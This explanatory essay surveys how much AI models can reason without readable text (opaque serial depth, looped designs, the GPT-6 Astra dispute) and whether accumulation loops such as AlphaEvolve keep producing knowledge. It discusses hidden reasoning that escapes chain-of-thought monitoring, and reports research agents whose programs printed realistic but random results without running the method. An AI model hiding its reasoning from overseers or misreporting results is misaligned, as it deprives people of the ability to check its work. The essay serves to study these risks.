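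Another reader replied that this happens when nobody checks the output against the world. The copies could run experiments, have people review the results, and turn them into papers, then textbooks, before anyone trained on them. The reader compared training on the copies' raw reasoning to giving a schoolchild the notebooks of a million graduate students. This seems a good answer for mathematics, where Lean could reject every faulty proof before training, but it is weaker for fields where a mistake may take ten years to show up.

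Byrnes also sees a safety problem, because over many years a loop would replace much of what the models first learned from people. He expects the models to become more ruthless if the loop selects replacements by whether they get results, and he expects the loop to go badly wrong if it uses some other standard. He has not shown that these are the only possibilities, but his argument gives developers a reason to watch how a loop changes a model's aims as well as its knowledge.

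Training a successor also loses the record that readable notes keep of where a conclusion came from. Suppose the successor recommends a drug because of a pattern in 40 of the million reports it was trained on. The developer may still have every report, but the weights contain no list of those 40. If one of the 40 turns out to be wrong, deleting it from the files will not remove its effect on the model.

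## How much a model can work out before it writes anything down

The reassuring argument assumes that a model can take only a few steps of thought in private. Byrnes's linear algebra example assumes that a model can run out of layers before it understands a new subject. Both depend on how much a model can work out before it writes the next token. Researchers can calculate an upper limit on this for models whose designs are public. But OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and people disagree about why Astra can do so much more in private than earlier models.

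### Why a transformer has a limit

A transformer is a stack of layers, and large models often have 60 or more. For each token in the text, the model feeds a list of numbers into the bottom layer. Each layer changes the list, using what the model has already computed for earlier tokens, and passes it up. The top layer's output determines the next token.

Byrnes's argument relies on the fact that information can move up the stack of layers or across to later tokens, but can't move down until the model writes a token. That token enters at the bottom of the stack, so every layer can use it on the next pass. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing out your working on a hard maths problem, and says that even the leading models can't solve a complex problem in one go.

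Before it writes anything down, a model can do many calculations at once but only a limited number one after another. Suppose it has to add up a million numbers. It can add them in pairs to get 500,000 sums, add those in pairs to get 250,000, and have the answer after 20 rounds. That is almost a million additions but only 20 steps in sequence. Other problems are harder to divide up because each step needs the result of the one before.

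### What the theory shows

Computer scientists use circuits to study this kind of limit. A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations, called gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. Depth measures how long the calculation would take with unlimited processors.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise earlier work showing that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what very shallow circuits can if it writes nothing down. Depending on the technical assumptions, the depth of these circuits either stays the same as the input gets longer or grows with the logarithm of its length, in which case doubling the input adds only a fixed number of steps. Most experts believe that such circuits cannot solve some problems that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time, though nobody has proved it. One such problem is planning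 a series of actions when the result of each depends partly on chance.

A chain of thought removes this limit. A model can work through a deep circuit one gate at a time, writing down each result and reading it back when a later gate needs it. With enough room to write, it could in principle do any calculation that an ordinary computer can do in reasonable time.

These results describe what happens as problems get longer and longer while the model stays the same size. They don't show where the limit is for a particular model, which might handle every planning problem that anyone cares about or hardly any. They also describe what a transformer could do with the best possible weights, which training may not find.

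### Counting the steps

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed opaque serial depth to quantify the limit for a real model. They count gates rather than layers, because designers disagree about what a layer is. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number.

Many different circuits can compute the same thing, so they define a network's depth using the shallowest:

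depth of a network = the smallest value, over all allowed circuits that compute the same function, of the longest path through the circuit

A circuit is allowed only if its size is at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without this rule, a huge table listing the right output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit, so almost no computation would count as deep.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a model's calculation that does not pass through any point people can read, such as a token. For a standard model, this is the depth of the deepest single pass, however long the answer is.

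They work through a very small network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

1. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero. The four units work at the same time, so this takes 2 steps.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies the four results by weights (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and replaces a negative sum with zero (1 step). This takes 4 steps.
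3. The output multiplies the four new results by weights (1 step) and adds them up (2 steps). This takes 3 steps.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, although the network does 47 operations altogether. The 9 is an upper bound, because a shallower circuit might do the same thing. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably impossible in practice, so the figures for real models are upper bounds too.

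For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds are 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion weights, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many weights as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. The length of the text affects the bound even less. Doubling it adds 20 steps for the largest model, whose bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens.

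A model can also have more weights without being deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tested a design with 91 billion weights that uses only about 11 billion for each token. An automatic calculator gave it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-weight Gemma. The design had only 28 layers, which probably explains much of the difference. The calculator's figures are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand.

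### Designs that would raise the limit

The limit depends heavily on the model's design. In the formulas below, L is the number of layers, D is the length of the list of numbers the model keeps for each token, and T is the number of tokens. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how fast the depth grows rather than how large it is.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
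|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer with an unwritten chain of thought of N steps | L × N × (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | no limit in terms of L, D and T |

A recurrent network passes its internal state from each token to the next. A path through it can go up L layers and across T tokens, so the depth depends on L + T. When the text is long, T is much larger than L, so doubling the text almost doubles the depth.

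In an unwritten chain of thought, the model feeds the output of its top layer directly back into its bottom layer instead of turning it into a text token. Each step deepens the computation by another full pass through the model.

An unreadable memory is worse still, because private reasoning can continue from one session to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say you could put an upper limit on the depth of this reasoning by counting how many times the model writes to the memory, but the limit would probably be too high to reassure anyone. A memory made of readable text doesn't add to the depth.

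Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, first published their own version of the measure in September 2026. They count any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one as a single gate, and they limit a circuit to 10²⁶ gates. Such a gate can do several of the simpler operations at once, so their depths are lower. They put the smallest Gemma 3 model at 1,954 rather than 4,490. Depths from the two methods therefore can't be compared directly.

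Their approximate formula for a standard transformer is:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here d is the length of the list for each token (the D in the table), S is the number of tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers, which takes log₂ n steps for n numbers. For the smallest Gemma model, which has 26 layers, the formula gives 1,976, very close to the figure from the detailed calculation.

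A model with 100 layers, lists of 8,192 (2¹³) numbers and a text of about a million (2²⁰) tokens has a depth of about 8,900, because each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 20 + 17 = 89. Doubling the length of the text would raise the model's depth to 9,000, doubling the length of the lists would raise it to 9,300, and doubling the number of layers would raise it to 17,800. If the same model took 1,000 unwritten reasoning steps, its depth would be about 8.9 million.

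Each of the 8,900 steps in this model's depth is a tiny piece of arithmetic, much smaller than a step of reasoning. If every step of reasoning took at least one layer, the model could do at most 100 in a pass, and would probably do far fewer.

Sheffield and colleagues found no reasoning model with public weights and a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any secret one had more than twice that. They estimate that depth will grow about 22% a year if developers keep the standard design and increase their training computation fivefold each year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take more than 30 years, but a switch to long unwritten chains of thought could produce the same increase in one release.

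Sheffield and colleagues also count most methods that train a model on a text while it is answering, such as the test-time training described earlier. The changes to the weights carry information from one step to the next in a form people can't read. If Byrnes is right that new insight needs this kind of learning, a model that can do it may also be able to do much more reasoning that people can't read. Sheffield and colleagues don't count ordinary training between sessions, which they treat as something the developer does to the model rather than part of its reasoning.

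### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth in Astra. A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, sends its intermediate results through the same layers more than once before it writes a token. For example, Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model with public weights, sends each token through its 22 layers twice, which makes it about as deep as a 44-layer model while storing weights for only 22.

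The report caused alarm. According to Hashim, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind Redwood's measure, said that if it was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, also describes looping as part of Astra's design, and reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning readable. Several experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

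OpenAI has said little about the design. Its *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, does not mention looping or recurrent depth. But Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said in response to the report that the depth of computation in its leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

If Pachocki's figure covers everything Astra does between one readable token and the next, it rules out anything close to 1,000 unwritten steps but still allows a design that goes through its layers twice. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth either, so the statement gives only a ratio, not an absolute depth. Sheffield and colleagues add that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or a little shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models it replaced, an increase that would usually take several years.

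OpenAI's way of counting may also have a loophole. A transformer stores its intermediate results for each token, and in some looped designs the results from a late loop overwrite those from an early one to save space. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has room for only five sets of results, so the sixth loop's results overwrite the first's. In its first loop on the next token, the model reads the sixth loop's results from the previous token, so information passes from a later loop to an earlier one without going through the text. This can happen again at every token, even if the words the model writes are meaningless filler. Over 1,000 tokens, the longest path that bypasses the text could therefore run through thousands of loops, even though no token gets more than ten.

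A critic on LessWrong raised this in September and pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it measured depth for one token or for a whole answer. There is no evidence that Astra shares results this way, but another reader replied that if it did, OpenAI's public statements would be close to lies.

### What Astra can do without writing

Outsiders can't inspect Astra's design, but they can tell it to answer immediately and see how well it does. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives results for 37 sets of tasks on which Astra wrote no chain of thought (CoT). Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

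| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63 | 100 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 pattern puzzles | 1 | 55 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3 | 15 |

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about 3 minutes. The researchers think Astra's is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at 30 minutes for mathematics alone. The researchers had earlier predicted that models would reach 30 minutes by about the end of the decade.

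The estimate for Astra is rough because the tests were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, so there were too few failures to measure its limit. Fitting a curve to the short-answer results gave a time horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. When they instead left out the sets on which Astra scored almost perfectly, the estimate was 9 minutes.

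When one reader asked what justified the assumption that Astra would fail, the researchers replied that it already does badly on some puzzles that take people much less time, such as KenKen and sudoku. This seems reasonable, but it also suggests that a single time horizon doesn't describe Astra's abilities very well. A model that solves a problem in one pass when people need 30 minutes may have recognised the type of problem, or tried several approaches in parallel, rather than done the equivalent of 30 minutes of human thinking.

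The researchers also added meaningless counting, from 1 up to 500, to the end of each question, which raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 points. In a standard transformer, extra tokens allow more calculation in parallel but hardly lengthen the longest chain of sequential steps, so the gain would have to come from parallel work. In a looped model with the loophole described above, extra tokens would also lengthen that chain. The experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from parallel work alone or also from a longer chain.

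LatentMathBench, a test by the critic who raised the loophole, is meant to measure more directly how much a model can work out in sequence. The model gets the starting values of a few variables and a long list of changes to them, and must give one final value without writing any working. For example, if a = 5 and b = 3, the changes might be a = a − b, then b = b + a, then a = a + b. So a becomes 2, b becomes 5, and a becomes 7. Astra could handle lists about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times as long as GPT-4. The critic concluded that the depth OpenAI quotes is a poor guide to how much a model can work out in sequence.

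The critic later found that Astra could predict the answer on some long lists without doing all the steps, because multiplication and division make some results much more likely than others. For instance, if the last change divides a small number by a larger one and drops the remainder, the answer is 0 whatever happened before. The critic made new versions of the test that used only swaps, or only addition, subtraction and an operation on binary digits, none of which favour particular results. All the models did worse on these, but Astra was still ahead by a factor of about three.

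Even the corrected results don't show that Astra is three times as deep. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, as do two rearrangements, so a model could combine 64 swaps in pairs over six rounds instead of doing them one by one. We also don't know how many layers a model uses for each step. If a model with 100 layers uses ten for each step, it can do ten steps in a pass. If better training cuts this to three, the same model can do 33 steps without being any deeper.

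Looping could also help by letting a model use its earlier layers again, a benefit that the depth figure doesn't reflect. Suppose a model looks up facts about airports in its 20th layer but doesn't work out which city a question is about until its 50th. By then it is too late for a standard model to look up the airport, but a looped model runs the 20th layer again and could look it up there.

An informal test with questions of this kind fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. One question asked the model to take the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra got it right in all 20 attempts, and Sol 30% of the time. When the question replaced "Belgrade" with "the last national capital the Danube flows through", Astra's score fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When it also replaced "the Danube" with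 "the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace", Astra was right 20% of the time. So Astra can take more steps than Sol, but it still reaches its limit after four or five when some of the facts are obscure.

OpenAI has put more emphasis on training. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, says that as the first stage of training improves, models become much smarter even when they write no reasoning. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that models that are better at predicting text reason better without a chain of thought, and that some design changes also help. So design probably contributed to Astra's improvement, but outsiders can't tell how much.

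The question still seems open for GPT-6.2, the newer version of the model. OpenAI does not appear to have published a depth for it, and Pachocki's September statement was about the models of that time.

### What depth leaves out

Depth doesn't measure how much a model can do in parallel. Suppose a model compares a new patient with patterns from a million medical records and adds up the evidence. Adding it up takes only about 20 sequential steps, but a doctor could spend a lifetime on the same task. An idea can therefore be very hard for a person to check even if the model needed little depth to produce it. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation in a system that doesn't pass through readable text. Even a standard model does an enormous amount of this computation in one pass over a long document, and a group of models that shared their internal states could do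 far more.

Limited depth is probably a bigger obstacle to making plans. Sheffield and colleagues argue that a model can consider many strategies at once, but may have to revise one several times before it works. Each revision depends on the last, so a standard model would have to write some of the work down. A quick judgement about someone else's plan may need no revision.

Depth also doesn't measure the skill that training stores in the weights. A chess network with random weights plays random moves, and training improves its play without making it deeper.

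A long unwritten calculation is not necessarily useful. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, has an unusually high depth by Redwood's measure, mainly because it repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers. The rescaling accounts for about 12,200 steps and uses nothing the model has learned. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure. But even a better measure would not assess the quality of an idea, since one model could reach a worse plan in 1,000 unwritten steps than another finds in a single pass.

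## Whether accumulation loops keep producing new knowledge

A model that can work out only a little in one pass can write down the result, test it and start from there next time. If this process never levelled off, the limits on private reasoning would matter much less, because the model could use many small steps to reach ideas far beyond what it could work out in one pass.

Several systems now run accumulation loops, but a good result doesn't show that the loop was responsible. For example, Kulkarni's agents, which review one another's proofs, produced a method for extracting common phrases from private data that improved on a standard one by 5% to 84%, depending on the dataset. Because this compares only the two methods, researchers have to run the same system without the loop, on the same budget, to learn what the loop contributed.

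### Generations of learning agents

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*. They trained small agents by reinforcement learning on three tasks: recalling a hidden sequence of digits, visiting markers on a grid in a hidden order, and finding a short route between cities whose positions the agents could not fully see. Each new agent started without its predecessors' knowledge but could watch the best agent of the previous generation. The chance of seeing that agent fell steadily to zero, so the new agent eventually had to act alone.

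On every task, the generations did better than a single agent that got as much practice as all of them together. In one version of the digit task, where learning changed the agents' weights, the generations needed only one handover to beat an agent that had trained for as long as five generations. Cook and colleagues think the long-trained agent settled too early on whatever it had learned first.

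In another version, the weights stayed fixed and only the agents' temporary memory changed, yet scores rose from one generation to the next. So accumulation does not always require changing the weights. But these agents passed on an order of digits or markers, which is much simpler than the new concepts Byrnes has in mind.

On the digit task, agents that had trained with a nearly perfect demonstrator relied too much on copying and accumulated less. On the route task, the version that changed the weights improved little after the second generation. All three tasks have a best possible score, so the experiment could not show whether a loop can keep improving indefinitely.

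### Agents that read earlier agents' papers

In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) tried something closer to real research. They had OpenAI's o3-mini run a simulated laboratory that wrote 40 papers, one after another, on how to get a weaker model to solve more of a set of 500 mathematics problems. Before writing each paper, the laboratory read five papers by people and five of its own.

The weaker model's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2%. When the laboratory could not read its own earlier papers, accuracy stalled between 73.4% and 73.8% after about ten papers. The difference between the two versions of the laboratory is only about 22 problems, and the best of 40 methods will score well partly by luck, but both versions had the same chance to be lucky. The best method also helped on other tests, such as medical licensing questions, where it raised the score from 74.9% to 81.6%.

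Three laboratories that shared their papers reached 79.8%, 1.6 points higher than the single laboratory. They got to 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. But they took three times the effort, writing 120 papers in total and costing about $280 instead of $92.

The winning method has the model reason along several paths and combine the answers according to its confidence in each. Schmidgall and Moor found that the better discoveries were partly new but mostly variations on known methods. They also had to check the code and output behind every accuracy figure they reported, because some of the agents' programs printed realistic but random results without running the method. An agent that later reads the archive could rely on such results unless somebody also checks the papers in it.

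### What memory is worth to newer agents

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test. Five agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked through series of three to five related problems, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the equation behind some data. The agents usually had 30 minutes for each problem, and their weights did not change. One copy of each agent kept its files and its whole session from one problem to the next, while another started fresh every time.

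A quarter of the way through the allotted time, agents with memory led copies without it by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still doing better with memory. In a further test, Qin and colleagues gave agents relevant notes, shuffled notes or no notes. Relevant notes changed how the agents began and what they tried, but did not consistently improve the final result.

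A fresh agent, then, could usually rediscover in half an hour whatever the other agent had remembered, perhaps because the problems were small. The Polar Inuit could not reinvent the kayak in 40 years, and memory might help much more in a test with problems of that kind.

Memory can also hinder discovery. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran agents on four tasks where a program could score every attempt, such as a programming contest and speeding up code. The agents improved quickly and then levelled off, whether they worked alone, side by side or as a team that shared its solutions. As their sessions grew longer, the agents reasoned less and made smaller changes. The team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines of code to 30.

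The researchers then took agents that had levelled off on the contest problem and gave each agent 30 more attempts. Some continued as before. Others lost their sessions and all their earlier solutions except the best one.

| Agents that had levelled off | Gain if they continued | Gain if they forgot |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four agents working separately | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Team of four sharing solutions | 1.4% | 9.2% |

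Runs with forgetting also cost little more than half as much as runs without it, because the agents had less text to read. The figures are averages of three runs that varied a lot, but forgetting helped in all three arrangements. But it did not remove the limit. In the main experiment, the agents' score on this problem rose by 11.2% after the first round of forgetting, 4.8% after the second and 1.7% after the third. Tan and colleagues expected this, since most of their tasks have a best possible score.

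These agents still accumulated some knowledge, because the best solution contained most of what had worked. But they lost the record of how they got there, including the failures. That may be fine for a contest program, which anyone can run again, but it would be a poor way to keep the evidence that a drug is safe.

Other work also finds that storing more is not enough. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which several specialized memory systems did worse than simply leaving recent history in the context window. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world where language-model agents could make objects and leave them for others. The agents built up a culture only when scarcity, limits on what each agent could take in, and shared objects reinforced one another. Under other conditions, their societies collapsed or stopped developing.

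*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) gives more reason for scepticism. Smith built an agent that had to state a hypothesis, predict a result, write code, test it and compare the outcome with the prediction. The agent wrote a new program for finding short patterns in DNA where proteins attach. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.842, compared with 0.803 for the standard tool.

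Smith then tested whether the method had helped, using a plan he had written in advance. He compared ten versions of the loop with the much simpler procedure of asking the same model for fresh solutions and keeping the best. Seven versions failed to beat the simple procedure. The full scientific method did worse than the simple procedure and used seven to eight times as many tokens.

Smith's evidence doesn't quite support his conclusion that such agents "do not reason their way past what training placed in the weights". The version that did best was itself a loop, in which the model saw the problem, the required format and its own last attempt. The experiment also used mainly one problem, whose solution was short enough for the model to write in one go. Sampling should do much worse when a solution depends on twenty discoveries that have to come in order.

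### Breeding programs

The best-known loop of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

1. A person supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a scorer that runs any new program and gives it one or more numbers.
2. The system picks a parent from its database of earlier programs, along with a few others for inspiration.
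3. A language model reads these programs and their scores and proposes changes to the parent.
4. The scorer runs the changed program, often on easy tests first so that bad ideas fail cheaply.
5. The system stores promising programs in the database, and the cycle repeats.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection. The language models supply the variation, and the scorer determines which programs survive. The database also keeps a variety of programs, because a weaker one may lead to programs that the current best does not. The language models' weights stay fixed, so anything the system accumulates is in the programs.

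AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of numbers, including complex numbers, with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. The saving over Strassen's method grows with size, because a computer can treat a large grid as a 4-by-4 grid of smaller grids and use the same method to multiply those. For grids of 4,096 by 4,096, it can do this six times. Since (48/49)⁶ is about 0.88, AlphaEvolve's method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's at that size.

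Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer for about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. In one case, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central sphere in 11-dimensional space, one more than the previous record.

### How much of this is accumulation

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time to see which mattered on the matrix and sphere problems. In one version, the language model always received the original program instead of the best ones so far. This version did clearly worse with the same amount of computation, so building on earlier programs helped on these problems. The program behind the 48-multiplication method came from 15 successive changes.

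Studies of similar systems suggest that accumulation is often shallower than this. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs, each of 100 rounds, from four other program-breeding systems. The winning program typically had a chain of only four to six ancestors, and most of the other rounds did not lead to it. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, and this share grew during almost every run.

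Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of some runs and used an ordinary tuning tool to adjust their numbers, with only 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. In those 13 cases, a much simpler tool could do most of what the later rounds had done.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) likewise found that simple methods rivalled elaborate ones in several fields. It warns that some apparent gains come from knowledge that people put into the setup. For example, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions.

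The results are still useful. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's review of the system's first year, reports that AlphaEvolve cut certain errors in reading DNA by 30% and designed quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. The system also improved a model that plans the flow of power through electricity grids, raising the rate at which the model found workable plans from 14% to over 88%. By July 2026, all of Google's cloud customers could use AlphaEvolve (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

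*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. In *Organon* (2026), the agent also decides what the loop stores. On one task, it had been storing the last 2,000 characters of each worker's report. It switched to the first 6,000 after finding that the endings contained less information than the opening summaries.

Accumulation loops have had many successes, but in each case somebody could state the goal as a number before the search began. AlphaEvolve's designers acknowledge that it does not cover problems that need manual experiments.

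### When the loop has to judge itself

Where no automatic scorer exists, developers often let a model judge the work. This can stall a loop even if the judge is fairly good. Suppose the real quality of new ideas varies with a spread of s, the judge's errors have a spread of e, and both follow independent bell curves. If the loop always keeps the idea with the highest mark, the share of the possible improvement it actually gets is

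share = s / √(s² + e²)

When the ideas vary in quality as much as the judge's errors vary, the loop gets about 71% of the improvement it would get with a perfect judge. As the work improves, the differences in quality between ideas often shrink, while the judge's errors stay the same size. When those differences are a tenth as large as the errors, the share falls to 10%, and the loop mostly selects ideas that the judge overrated.

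In practice, models have evaluated results poorly. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. The survey also examined nine research systems that ran a complete loop by themselves. Only one had an independently validated check inside the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

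The most extreme case is a model that trains only on its own output, with no judge. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) demonstrates it with a very simple model that predicts each word from the two before it, because the knowledge in such a model can be counted exactly. The first generation was trained on the writings of Charles Darwin or Herman Melville, and each later generation was trained on text the previous one generated.

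After 12 generations, the model had lost four in five of its rare words. Its perplexity on human text, which measures how badly it predicts that text, had risen by a factor of 7.7 for Darwin and 4.1 for Melville. A sample from the last generation reads "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept."

Chance alone can explain a loss of this size. Suppose a word appears once in a text of a million words, and the model writes a new text of the same length in which every word is, on average, as common as before. There is about a 37% chance that the word won't appear in the new text. If it doesn't, it is absent from the next generation's training text and cannot come back. After 12 generations, there is an 86% chance that the word is gone.

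In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, adding any share of fresh data stopped model collapse. The paper compares this to migration, which is also how the Polar Inuit got the kayak back. If a developer keeps training on the original human text, any word the model has lost can return. AI companies have that text, so model collapse is not a strong reason to expect their loops to fail.

But keeping the old text only preserves knowledge the model already had. New knowledge has to come from another source, and the loop needs a way to distinguish it from new mistakes.

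### 950 agents and an enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted to edit genes. Together the agents worked for almost 20,000 hours, about as many as a person works in ten years.

The claim to a discovery is in dispute. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*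 (2026), Anthropic said it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

The case is better evidence for wide search than for new ideas, whoever is right about the credit. Agents can divide up a database, and most can search their part without waiting for the others' results. They can also recognise a system that resembles CRISPR using concepts biologists already have. If Mestre is right that the findings are the same, a small human team had also made this discovery.

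In early October nobody knew what the enzymes do. Finding out would be a better test of an accumulation loop, because each experiment would depend on the results of earlier ones.

### The race for high-ranking curves

The second case comes from number theory. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Mathematicians look for solutions where x and y are whole numbers or fractions, and they can make new ones from old ones by drawing lines. The point (3, 5) is on this curve, because 5² = 3³ − 2. The line that just touches the curve at that point meets it again at another solution, x = 129/100 and y = 383/1000.

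The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others in this way, apart from a finite number of special ones. The curve y² = x³ − 2 has rank 1. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, so mathematicians look for curves with higher ranks than any found so far.

Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), an article in Quanta Magazine, reports that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

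This was new knowledge, and anyone with a computer can check it by putting the points into the equation and confirming that they are independent. But the central idea was 20 years old, and the searches found better examples without settling whether ranks have a limit, a question no list of examples could settle. AI has had deeper successes in mathematics, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that same November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Still, the curves show that a record can keep rising even when nobody has had a new idea about the problem.

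### AI research that speeds up AI research

A loop through AI research could have much larger effects, because a better model can improve every other loop. In an early example from 2025, AlphaEvolve sped up one important piece of the software that trains Gemini, the model it runs on, by an average of 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The optimization work took days instead of months. Google DeepMind says in its 2026 review that engineers now regularly use AlphaEvolve to design the company's next AI chips.

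Making that piece of software 23% faster reduced total training time by only 1%, so it must take up about 5% of training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous, training would still take about 95% as long as before.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much AI might speed up a whole company. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would finish about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true speedup could be lower, because Claude takes time and people have to supervise it. It could also be higher, because people use AI for much of the remaining work and because cheap AI labour allows experiments that nobody would otherwise have run.

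METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) estimates that time horizons, the length of the tasks AI can do, double about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks, or grow about tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Laboratories do not speed up in proportion to these time horizons, since they may still have to wait for training runs to finish.

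Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first improvement takes a year, and each improvement makes all later research 20% faster. If each one needs 10% more work than the last, the second will take 11 months and the third about 10. If each needs 30% more work, the second will take 13 months, and progress will slow even though the researchers are working faster. Tan and colleagues' agents made shrinking gains on a single problem within four rounds, but AI research has many problems, and solving one can open up others.

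The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects the loop to speed up. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. For the forecast to come true, the loop only has to keep its pace for about another year.

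## Whether checking an idea is easier than producing it

If AI comes to do most research, people's main job will be to check it. How hard that will be depends largely on the kind of idea. A computer can check the factors of a huge number instantly, while an expert can study a military strategy for a month and still misjudge it.

### Where checking is plainly easier

The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Finding the first factor by trying the primes in order, starting with 2, takes 24 attempts, while checking the answer takes one multiplication, 89 × 97. The difference in effort grows quickly as the numbers get larger. Cook points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) that with two 1,000-digit primes, checking the answer takes a split second but finding it is practically impossible.

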